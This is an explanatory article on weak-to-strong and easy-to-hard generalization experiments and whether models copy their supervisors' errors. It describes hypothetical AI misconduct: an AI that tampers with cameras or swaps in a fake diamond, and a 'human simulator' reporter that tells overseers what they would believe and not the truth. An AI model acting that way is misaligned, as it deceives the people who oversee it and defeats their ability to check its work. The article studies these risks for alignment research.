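# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization as evidence on whether models copy their supervisors' mistakes

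## The claim that training fits the evaluator, and how it can be tested

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained on a less capable supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trained only on correctly labelled easy examples performs well on hard ones. Researchers study both partly because of a long-standing worry that a model trained on human feedback may learn what people would say, including their mistakes, when developers want it to learn what is true.

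The worry comes from how developers train these models. They first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which teaches it a great deal about the world and about people. They then finetune it on examples of a task, each labeled by a person (for instance, with whether an answer is correct or which of two replies is better). Finetuning adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower the loss, which measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels.

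Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a pretrained model into an assistant, contains the same step. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people compare several replies to the same query, a reward model learns to predict which reply they preferred, and the assistant is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Whether a reply is true affects this training only by affecting which replies people choose.

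The evaluator-fitting claim is that a model trained on an evaluator's judgements will learn to predict those judgements, mistakes included, and not the truth.

### Labels and the person behind them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked through an early version of the claim in 2016. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he imagines developers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry. Her button presses are the labels. A causal chain runs from the strawberry through her eyes, beliefs and finger to the button, and a learner could take any link in that chain to be what the labels are about.

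The later links fit the labels better. If she mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, her label matches the concept "what this person takes for a strawberry" rather than the concept "strawberry". If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, her beliefs don't explain the label either, and a model with information about the floor would be more accurate if it used it. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently capable learner, the classifier that best fits the labels always takes the labeller into account.

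In 2022 he summarised the argument in point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that attempts to align very capable AI will fail. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that faithfully learns their ratings gets a distorted picture of what they want. He also claims that a system which perfectly maximised such ratings would kill its operators. Experiments that measure only the accuracy of predictions cannot settle this further claim, because it concerns what a powerful agent does with a target once it has one.

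A model of the evaluator can also help lower the loss where the evaluator makes no outright errors. A commenter under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that many strings of text can express the same correct answer, so the model needs a fairly good understanding of a person to produce the one that person would have written.

### The argument from the loss

The core of Yudkowsky's argument is a fact about loss functions, and it is short enough to derive. Take a task with yes-or-no answers. For an example x, let p(x) be the probability that the supervisor labels x "yes", and let q be the probability of "yes" that the model outputs. The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, and its expected value on x is

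L(q) = −p(x) ln q − (1 − p(x)) ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q is −p(x)/q + (1 − p(x))/(1 − q), which equals zero exactly when q = p(x). With unlimited data and enough capacity to represent any pattern, the model with the lowest loss therefore outputs the probability of each label given the example. The true answer does not appear in the formula, so it affects the model's output only by influencing the labels.

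Whether the resulting model repeats the supervisor's mistakes depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets a random 300 of them wrong, an example whose true answer is "yes" has a 70% chance of being labeled "yes". The best-fitting model therefore gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when the true answer is "yes" and 0.3 when it is "no". If any probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the model is right on all 1,000 examples. Its loss is about 0.61 per example, and no model can achieve a lower loss, because the wrong labels can't be predicted from the examples.

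The same 300 mistakes could instead fall on a recognisable class of examples. For instance, the supervisor might misread every question that contains a double negative and answer every other question correctly. The example then determines the label completely, so the best-fitting model reaches zero loss by giving the wrong answer to every double negative with full confidence. A model that gave the true answer everywhere, with the same confidence throughout, could get a loss no lower than 0.61. Both supervisors are 70% accurate, but one produces a student that answers every question correctly and the other produces a student that repeats every mistake.

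A random error is a wrong label that nothing in the example predicts, while a systematic error follows a pattern in the examples. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on what the example contains. The slip on the banana peel is a random error if the camera shows only the pedestal, but a systematic one if the camera also shows the floor.

A model trained to fit its supervisor's labels copies the supervisor's mistakes when the supervisor is wrong more often than right on some kind of example that the model can recognise. If the supervisor misreads 40% of double negatives, and nothing predicts which ones, the right label is still the more probable one, so the best-fitting model answers correctly even though the errors follow a pattern. When the supervisor is wrong more often than right, the model can even be less accurate than its supervisor. For example, if half of all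 examples belong to a difficult class, and the supervisor unpredictably mislabels 60% of that class but labels the other half of the examples correctly, the supervisor is 70% accurate overall. The best-fitting model gives the majority label for the difficult class, so it gets that entire class wrong and is only 50% accurate.

When the supervisor is a trained model that always gives the same label to the same example, all its errors are systematic in principle. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that ordinary training on infinite data would produce perfect imitation. But the pattern of errors may be too complex for a particular student to learn. A systematic error is simulable if that student can learn to predict it. Errors that are not simulable can act much like noise in the student's training.

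### The diamond and the camera

The argument so far depends on the evaluator making mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how a model could learn to report human opinion even if every training label were correct.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would rate well. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage, and some of the plans that look best swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering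 somewhere in its computation to predict what a compromised camera will show. The researchers ask how to train the system to report that hidden information.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Nobody can reliably answer these questions about the clever plans, but developers can let a weak AI run the vault for a while, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on people's answers about those simple cases.

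Two different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator expresses in human terms what the predictor has inferred about the world. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator works out what a person who saw only the actions and the predicted footage would believe, and reports that. The two give identical answers in the simple cases. But when a sophisticated plan leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

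If people made systematic mistakes in the simple cases, the human simulator would reach the lower loss by copying them. If they made none, the two reporters would have the same loss, and which one training produced would depend on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some patterns before others when several fit the data equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blogger's introduction to the subject, instead compares the outcome to a coin flip.

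Christiano and colleagues do not predict that training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would translate, because the predictor has already inferred what happened. But they want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one believable situation in which it fails. Their report is strong evidence that correct labels on easy cases do not guarantee honest answers on hard ones. It does not estimate how often the failure would occur, which is an empirical question.

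They do offer a reason why inductive bias might favour the simulator. A predictor might model the world as a grid of cells, while people think in terms of objects. The translator then has to store the cell pattern of each kind of object, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, which grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator could be both simpler and faster than the translator.

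Better labels are only a limited help. Developers could have a person plan the break-in and then label it, since the planner knows about tricks an observer would miss. But a reporter that made the best inference any person could make from the footage would match those labels too, and it would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

### Three things the claim asserts

These arguments support different parts of the evaluator-fitting claim, and one can accept some of them and reject the rest.

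One part of the claim concerns whether the model with the lowest possible loss copies the evaluator's mistakes. By the derivation above, it does so on any recognisable kind of example that people get wrong more often than right, but not where their mistakes are scattered. The derivation doesn't settle which kind of mistakes people make. In point 20, Yudkowsky mainly asserts that they make the first kind.

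Another part of the claim is that real training, with limited data and steps, arrives at or near that model. The derivation doesn't imply this. Burns and colleagues give the main reason to doubt it, which is that a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the labels need only indicate which of its existing abilities to use. A few thousand flawed labels might be enough for that but far too few to convey the supervisor's peculiarities.

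*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about point 20, discusses a version of this issue, though about an AI's goals and not its predictions. One participant holds that training will favour pursuing high ratings over pursuing what the ratings stand for, because high ratings earn more reward wherever the two differ during training. The other suspects that simple ideas such as "don't hurt the humans" take hold early, before the system has a detailed model of the rating process, and wonders whether later training would really remove every trace of them. The first participant is describing where training would end if it ran long enough, and the second is asking whether it gets that far.

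Christiano and colleagues give a rough estimate that if a learner needs only 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter, it can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, because it will probably see no errors before it finds that reporter. They consider bad labels the more tractable half of the problem, partly for this reason and partly because developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or train a second model to point out possible mistakes in human judgements. An error rate below 1 in 10,000 is far lower than the 30% in the example above. Mathematical work on limited data and capacity gives more exact conditions under which a student drops its supervisor's errors.

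The remaining part concerns hard cases that nobody labelled. The loss covers only the training examples, so the model's behaviour on these cases depends on which of several well-fitting patterns it learned. The SmartVault argument applies only to this part. A model could pass every test of whether it copies the errors in its labels and still act as a human simulator on cases that humans can't judge.

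### Two experimental designs

Weak-to-strong experiments mainly test whether real training produces the copying model. Yudkowsky suggested in 2016 that a toy version of his problem should include a labeller who sometimes makes systematic errors, and a small language model can play that role. In the design that Burns and colleagues introduced, the experimenters first finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. They then use its predictions on new examples as labels to finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student. Finally, they finetune a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy, the strong ceiling, represents what the larger model can do when taught properly. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can check whether the student's answers match those or the supervisor's. Students are often more accurate than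 their supervisors, which would not happen if they copied every answer.

Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their design, both of which make copying look less likely than it may be with human supervisors. First, a future model trained on a vast amount of human writing will probably have a salient concept of what people would say, meaning one it readily picks up when finetuned or prompted. Today's large models may have no ready-made concept of what a particular small model would say. Second, pretraining text already contains human-level answers to human-level tasks, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

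Easy-to-hard experiments give evidence about how a model handles cases that nobody labelled. Experimenters sort a dataset by difficulty, for instance by school grade, finetune a model on correctly labelled easy examples only, and test it on the hard ones. This is close to the training plan for the SmartVault's reporter, with the hard questions standing in for the plans that people cannot follow. Because the training labels are correct, the model has no labelling errors to copy, and the experiment isolates how it extends what it learned. A low score on the hard examples may mean that the model reports what a weaker judge would say, or only that the questions are too hard for it. A comparison with the same model trained on hard examples helps to distinguish the two. A high score shows that the model went beyond the level of its training examples, but it rules out a human simulator only if the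 people being simulated would have got the hard questions wrong.

### Three measures

The most common summary of a weak-to-strong experiment is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the student is as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as it would be if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80%, and the student would score 90% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than the supervisor.

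Two other metrics measure copying directly. Agreement is the share of test examples on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. The error-copying rate is the share of the supervisor's test mistakes that the student repeats. The table shows all three metrics for the best-fitting models from the argument about the loss, with the strong ceiling at 100%.

| How the supervisor's 30% of errors fall | Student accuracy | PGR | Agreement | Error-copying rate |
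|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random over all examples | 100% | 1 | 70% | 0% |
| On every example in a recognisable 30% | 70% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| At random on 60% of a recognisable half | 50% | −0.67 | 80% | 100% |

A student can copy many of its supervisor's mistakes without this showing in the PGR. In the earlier example, the student is 80% accurate, its supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the PGR is 0.5. The student might repeat 200 of those mistakes and add none of its own, which gives an error-copying rate of 67% and an agreement of 90%. Or it might repeat 100 and add 100 new ones, which gives the same PGR but an error-copying rate of 33% and an agreement of 70%.

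The error-copying rate can overstate copying, because two models may both miss a question that is simply hard. On a yes-or-no task, if the student and supervisor are both wrong, their answers match. The model behind the 90% ceiling never saw the supervisor's labels, and it still gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong. If all 100 are among the supervisor's 300 mistakes, its error-copying rate is 33%, although it copied nothing. The student's rate should therefore be compared with the ceiling model's rate on the same questions, and only the excess is evidence that the student learned its supervisor's errors.

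## Experiments in which a smaller model labels the data

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large set of weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023. The student models were almost always more accurate than their supervisors, but they also repeated many of the supervisors' mistakes. It is harder to tell how many of those mistakes came from the labels and how many the students would have made anyway.

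### The OpenAI experiments

All the language models came from one series that shares GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in pretraining) spans seven orders of magnitude across the series, and GPT-4 used the most. The researchers paired supervisors and students of many sizes and trained them on three kinds of task.

The first kind consisted of 22 public language datasets, on subjects including science, reading comprehension, ethical judgement and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice item into several pairs of a question and a candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether the answer was right. Half the correct labels were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. The supervisor was trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half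 for the student. These labels were probabilities, so they included the supervisor's confidence in each answer.

In the chess task, a model reads the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and has to give the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and labelled another 50,000 with the move to which it gave the highest probability. The third task, reward modelling, used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT, in which people chose between replies in a conversation.

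The table gives results for naive finetuning, which means training on the supervisor's labels with no added loss term or filtering. PGR appears as a percentage.

| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
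| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

In some of the chess experiments, students with much weaker supervisors found fewer correct moves than the same model without finetuning. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the model already had some skill, and training on a weak supervisor's moves reduced that skill.

Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by using a chain of intermediate models, a method they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next, so that no student is much stronger than its supervisor. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off. The method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

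Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants, but it is also the least informative about truth, because its "correct" labels are people's preferences. The strong ceiling is therefore a model of human evaluators, including any predictable mistakes they make. A PGR of 100% would only mean that the student predicts their choices as well as a model trained on those choices directly. The low PGR shows that a large model does not easily recover human preferences from a small model's version of them, but it does not show whether the large model can tell which reply is actually better.

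Some of the shortfall in reward modelling came from the models' unfamiliarity with the material. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the models to reproduce the conversations and replies, without showing them which replies people preferred.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The best evidence of copying in these experiments comes from how a student changes during training. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then began to drop well before the end of the first pass through the data. A model that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise them and get worse at new ones, but these students had seen each example at most once. Burns and colleagues conclude that the students were learning the supervisor's errors. On a few language datasets, they also tracked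 the student's agreement with the supervisor during training, and often saw the student generalize first and then pick up the supervisor's errors.

To estimate the loss in performance, they checked students against the correct answers throughout training and kept the best version of each, which a developer without those answers could not do. Keeping the best version raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, the best version's PGR was about 15 points higher than the final version's, and about 10 points higher than that of the version a developer would choose by checking students against held-out labels from the supervisor.

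This order of events fits one participant's suspicion, in the dialogue on biased human ratings, that a model can learn a simple, correct idea before it learns to model the rater in detail. But more training on the same kind of labels then moved these students towards their supervisors' errors, as the other participant would expect.

### Agreement and repeated mistakes

With naive finetuning, students agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates across all three tasks and all model sizes, and often at rates noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, so when agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the two must share some mistakes.

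For yes-or-no tasks, the error-copying rate follows from three numbers that experimenters can easily report. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, A the student's accuracy and g their agreement. Every test question belongs to one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1:

- a: both are right
- b: only the supervisor is right
- c: only the student is right
- d: both are wrong

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so A = a + c, g = a + d and 1 − w = c + d. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − g = c − d, and subtracting this from the third gives 2d = (1 − w) − (A − g). Dividing d by the supervisor's share of mistakes gives the formula:

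error-copying rate = d / (1 − w) = 1/2 − (A − g) / (2(1 − w)).

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 78% accurate, and they agree on 82% of questions. The formula gives 1/2 + 0.04/0.60, so the student repeats about 57% of the supervisor's mistakes. Out of 100 questions, the supervisor misses 30. The student repeats 17 of those mistakes, corrects the other 13 and adds 5 of its own, so it is more accurate than its supervisor even though it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

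By the same formula, the rate is above one half exactly when agreement is higher than the student's own accuracy. Burns and colleagues report agreement below student accuracy in only a few settings, all with the added confidence loss described below. This suggests that in most of their yes-or-no experiments, the students repeated at least half of their supervisors' mistakes.

But a high rate does not by itself prove copying. Even if the student's mistakes in the example were unrelated to the supervisor's, the student would still repeat 22% of the supervisor's mistakes, because it is wrong on 22% of all questions. The proper baseline is how often the ceiling model makes the same mistakes on the same questions, but Burns and colleagues compare their students' answers only with the supervisors'.

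The lack of this baseline also affects their finding about size. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. The researchers found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate and were trained on the same labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's errors when finetuning data is limited. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, including ones the supervisor misses, so part of the trend would appear even if large and small students were equally prone to copying. The finding still counts against the idea that more capable students necessarily imitate more closely.

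### A comparison with a model trained on correct labels

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come close to the needed comparison. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all twelve pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study. They also finetuned each large model on correct labels, then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether this correctly trained model was.

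When the supervisor was wrong and the same large model trained on correct labels was right, the student gave the right answer 71.9% of the time on average. It therefore repeated about 28% of these supervisor mistakes. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

When the supervisor and the correctly trained model disagreed, the students sided with the supervisor 42% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. A model that had only learned to predict the supervisor would side with it almost always in both cases. The students took on some of the supervisor's mistakes, but less readily than its correct answers.

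The 28% is an imperfect measure of copying under naive finetuning. It is too high because two training runs of the same model never give identical answers, so a second copy trained on correct labels would also miss some of the questions that the first got right. But Goel and colleagues trained their students with the confidence loss, which discourages copying, so naive finetuning might well give a higher figure.

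The average accuracies allow a rough estimate of how many of the supervisor's mistakes a model would make without training on its labels. The supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the correctly trained models 86.3%, a PGR of about 46%. The researchers also give a higher ceiling of 89.2% for a model that combines the knowledge of the correctly trained model and the supervisor. If that ceiling counts every question that at least one of them answers correctly, both are wrong on 10.8% of questions. The supervisor is wrong on 20.8%, so the correctly trained model would share about half of the supervisor's mistakes without having seen its labels.

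On that reading, correct labels would have prevented the students' mistakes on 28% of the other half, or roughly one in seven of all the supervisor's mistakes. This estimate multiplies averages over different tasks and model pairs, so it could be well off. Still, it suggests that an error-copying rate of 50% or 60% may come largely from questions that both models find hard.

Goel and colleagues also asked which supervisors help most. They measured how similarly two models answer, using a score that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. In its simplest form, the score is

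(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example above, two unrelated models with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree on about 61% of questions. The observed agreement of 82% therefore gives a score of about 0.54. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

They applied the score to supervisors and students before weak-to-strong training. Students gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since the correlation shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. The rest is plausibly because a wrong label does the most harm when the student already tends toward the same mistake, which nothing in training then corrects.

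The researchers also compared 130 existing models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, which could reduce the gains from having one model supervise another. All of these results are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not make a model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

If a student knows the right answer and its labels teach it the wrong one, then giving more weight to its own opinion should help. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions even when the supervisor disagrees. For an example x, the full loss is

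L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

Here CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, and α sets how much that answer counts. The two parts are together equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label:

(1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but the student leans towards "no", so its rounded answer is 0. The blended label is 0.45 when α is 0.5 and about 0.23 when α is 0.75, so it favours "no" in both cases. Once α reaches 0.5, the blended label can never favour the supervisor's answer over the student's.

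A student trained this way from the start would mostly reinforce its first guesses. The researchers therefore start α at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student first learns the task from the supervisor's labels, and its own answers then count for more. The researchers also adjust the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This requires knowing that the dataset is balanced, and it made a significant difference in a few settings.

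With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also lowered agreement with the supervisor, mainly because students repeated fewer of its mistakes. Under naive finetuning with a large size gap, choosing when to stop training using correct answers instead of the supervisor's labels had raised PGR by about 15 points. With the confidence loss, it raised PGR by only about 5. Much of the shortfall under naive finetuning therefore seems to have come from copying that a different training objective could prevent.

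The researchers made the supervisor's labels harder to imitate by adding random noise to them. Students then reproduced the labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Several standard ways of limiting how much a model changes during finetuning did not help either.

The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, whether or not it is true, so it helps when those leanings are mostly right. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. If a student strongly tends to report what people would say, the loss could strengthen that tendency too.

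Another of their tests suggests that the right answers can remain available inside a student whose outputs follow flawed labels. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the large model before any finetuning was 72% accurate, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers finetuned the model on the supervisor's labels and then trained a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers.

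Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the student model, even though its outputs did not fully reflect them. In terms of the SmartVault example, the student contained information that a direct translator would have used. Extracting this information still required correct labels, which developers would lack on the questions that matter most.

### Replications with open models

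EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It used a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 25 datasets, including those from the OpenAI study. All models scored almost perfectly on four datasets. The student did better than its supervisor on each of the other 21.

This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or data. The default training in these experiments included the confidence loss, so they don't test naive finetuning alone. The group also measured performance by how well a model ranks "yes" examples above "no" examples, so its PGR values are only loosely comparable with those based on accuracy.

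EleutherAI had little success improving on the basic method. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the OpenAI results, where the loss also had little effect at comparable model sizes. The group also used trained students to relabel the data for fresh copies of the same model, and tried removing the labels that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the large model, but neither method helped consistently.

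Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had more success by ignoring some of the supervisor's labels. They trained a classifier to predict whether the large student model could already answer a question correctly. When the predicted chance was high, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks, with GPT-2 as supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as student.

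| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

The results depend heavily on the task. On SciQ, naive finetuning closed almost half of the gap. On BoolQ, the student scored only one point above its supervisor and 24 points below its ceiling, which is close to what full imitation would produce. Accuracy alone can't confirm imitation, because a student could reach the same score with different mistakes. The confidence loss made the BoolQ student worse than its supervisor, as one would expect if the student's own predictions on that task were often wrong.

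In a second set of experiments with a stronger supervisor, Lang and colleagues removed the step that selects which labels to skip. PGR on CosmosQA fell from 45% to 21%, the same as with naive finetuning. Skipping labels produced nearly all of the improvement on that task, which suggests that some of the supervisor's labels were harmful. However, the classifier that selects them was trained on correct labels from other datasets. The method works if developers have trustworthy answers for some tasks and the classifier also works on tasks where they have none.

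### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the experiments described so far, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from, but a human supervisor might have to judge material unlike anything in their training. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another.

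In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then labelled images that were blurred or otherwise degraded. The student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation. The earlier argument from the loss implies that this can happen when a supervisor is wrong more often than right on a recognisable class of examples. Unfamiliar images are a likely source of such errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that these errors caused the student's lower accuracy.

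Results were similarly poor on three further image tasks, which used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods. The average PGR with naive finetuning was 1.8%, and on the satellite images the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

Naive finetuning still gave a positive PGR on every shifted text task, from about 11% to 50% for product reviews and about 18% for medical exam questions. It also recovered 22% and 41% of the gap in two tests of training on preferences. Weak-to-strong generalization is therefore less reliable in an unfamiliar domain, but it can still occur.

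Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by using several supervisors. The student first trained on examples where all the supervisors agreed. Training then adjusted both the student and each supervisor's weight to reduce the mismatch between the student's answers and the weighted labels. With three supervisors, the average PGR on the shifted image tasks rose to 16%, compared with 10% when all supervisors counted equally.

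The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the greatest weight, although nothing in training indicated which one it was. Because the method favours labels that are easy for the student to fit, this suggests that accurate labels were easier for these students to fit than inaccurate ones. If the supervisors' errors had been the simplest pattern to learn, the result would have been the opposite.

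### Answers the student may already have seen

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text may already contain the answers to their tasks, a problem they call pretraining leakage. For instance, they think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appeared at least implicitly in GPT-4's pretraining text. Knowledge that no human has written down could be much harder to draw out from a model.

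The researchers responded with an experiment on images in which the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which learn to represent images without category labels. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures. They tested the probes on another 10,000.

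| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, although neither DINO model had seen a category label during pretraining. Jeon and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the second model and obtained a larger gain. The student scored 66.8%, compared with 54.9% for its supervisor and a ceiling of 74.5%. Leaked answers therefore cannot fully explain weak-to-strong generalization.

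The reply has limits. The DINO models hadn't seen the category names, but the categories are ordinary human ones, and the differences between them are visible in the pictures. That may not be true of knowledge beyond human reach. A linear probe is also a restricted student, because it can only combine features the model already has. It is therefore less able to learn AlexNet's particular mistakes than a fully finetuned model would be. The experiment is good evidence that leakage isn't the sole cause, but much weaker evidence about how often an unrestricted student would copy its supervisor's mistakes.

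### What the researchers concluded

Burns and colleagues were encouraged that students consistently outperformed their supervisors and that simple changes to training could help a great deal. But because a gap remained under naive finetuning, especially in reward modelling, they concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". None of their improvements worked on every task, and they describe these methods as proofs of concept that they would not recommend for deployed systems.

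Burns and colleagues see a limited role for the method. They adopt a plan that two of the co-authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had proposed earlier in 2023, in which developers first align a model just capable enough to do alignment research, then use it to help align more powerful ones. Developers would use weak-to-strong training on the first model, where the gap between supervisor and student might be moderate. The plan assumes that the pretrained model is not already deceptive, and that it has a natural concept of something like honesty for the labels to pick out. Burns and colleagues also think the method complements scalable oversight, a family of techniques that help people give better labels, for example by having models criticise each other's answers.

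EleutherAI relates these results to the argument from the loss by considering what the student favours before finetuning. The training labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts out favouring the truth because pretraining has made it more salient than the habits of one small model. On this view, a moderate amount of finetuning can leave the student closer to the truth than to its supervisor, but enough additional data would outweigh its starting preference. This is consistent with the students whose accuracy rose and then fell. It also means that a good result may not carry over to a different supervisor, task or amount of data.

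The group therefore argues that developers would have to check separately that the outcome was good, using a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, to score the student and to train the ceiling model. Without them, a developer could measure how often a student disagrees with its supervisor but couldn't tell which of the two is right.

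## Experiments with deliberately planted errors

A small model's mistakes are hard to study separately from the rest of its behaviour. Supervisors that make different kinds of mistakes usually differ in accuracy too, and many of their mistakes fall on questions the student would find hard anyway. Experimenters can avoid this by deliberately adding errors to correct labels. They can then train copies of the same student, each on a different set of labels, where the sets are equally accurate and differ only in where the errors fall. If the students differ by more than repeated runs normally do, the pattern of errors is the cause.

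Planted errors also make copying easier to recognise. Suppose all the wrong labels are on the longest questions, and a model trained on correct labels answers those questions well. If the student gets them wrong, it must have learned to do so from its labels.

### Supervisors that a student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues first tested a student that could simulate every one of its supervisor's errors. They ran the science questions from SciQ through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 series and recorded its internal activity on each question as a long list of numbers, called features. The supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first k features. They trained it on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then used it to label the remaining 13,000 for the student, a probe that could use more of the features. The student could always match the supervisor by ignoring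 the extra features.

The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on test questions much more often than the supervisors were right, which means the students had learned the supervisors' errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and the training method mildly penalised large weights.

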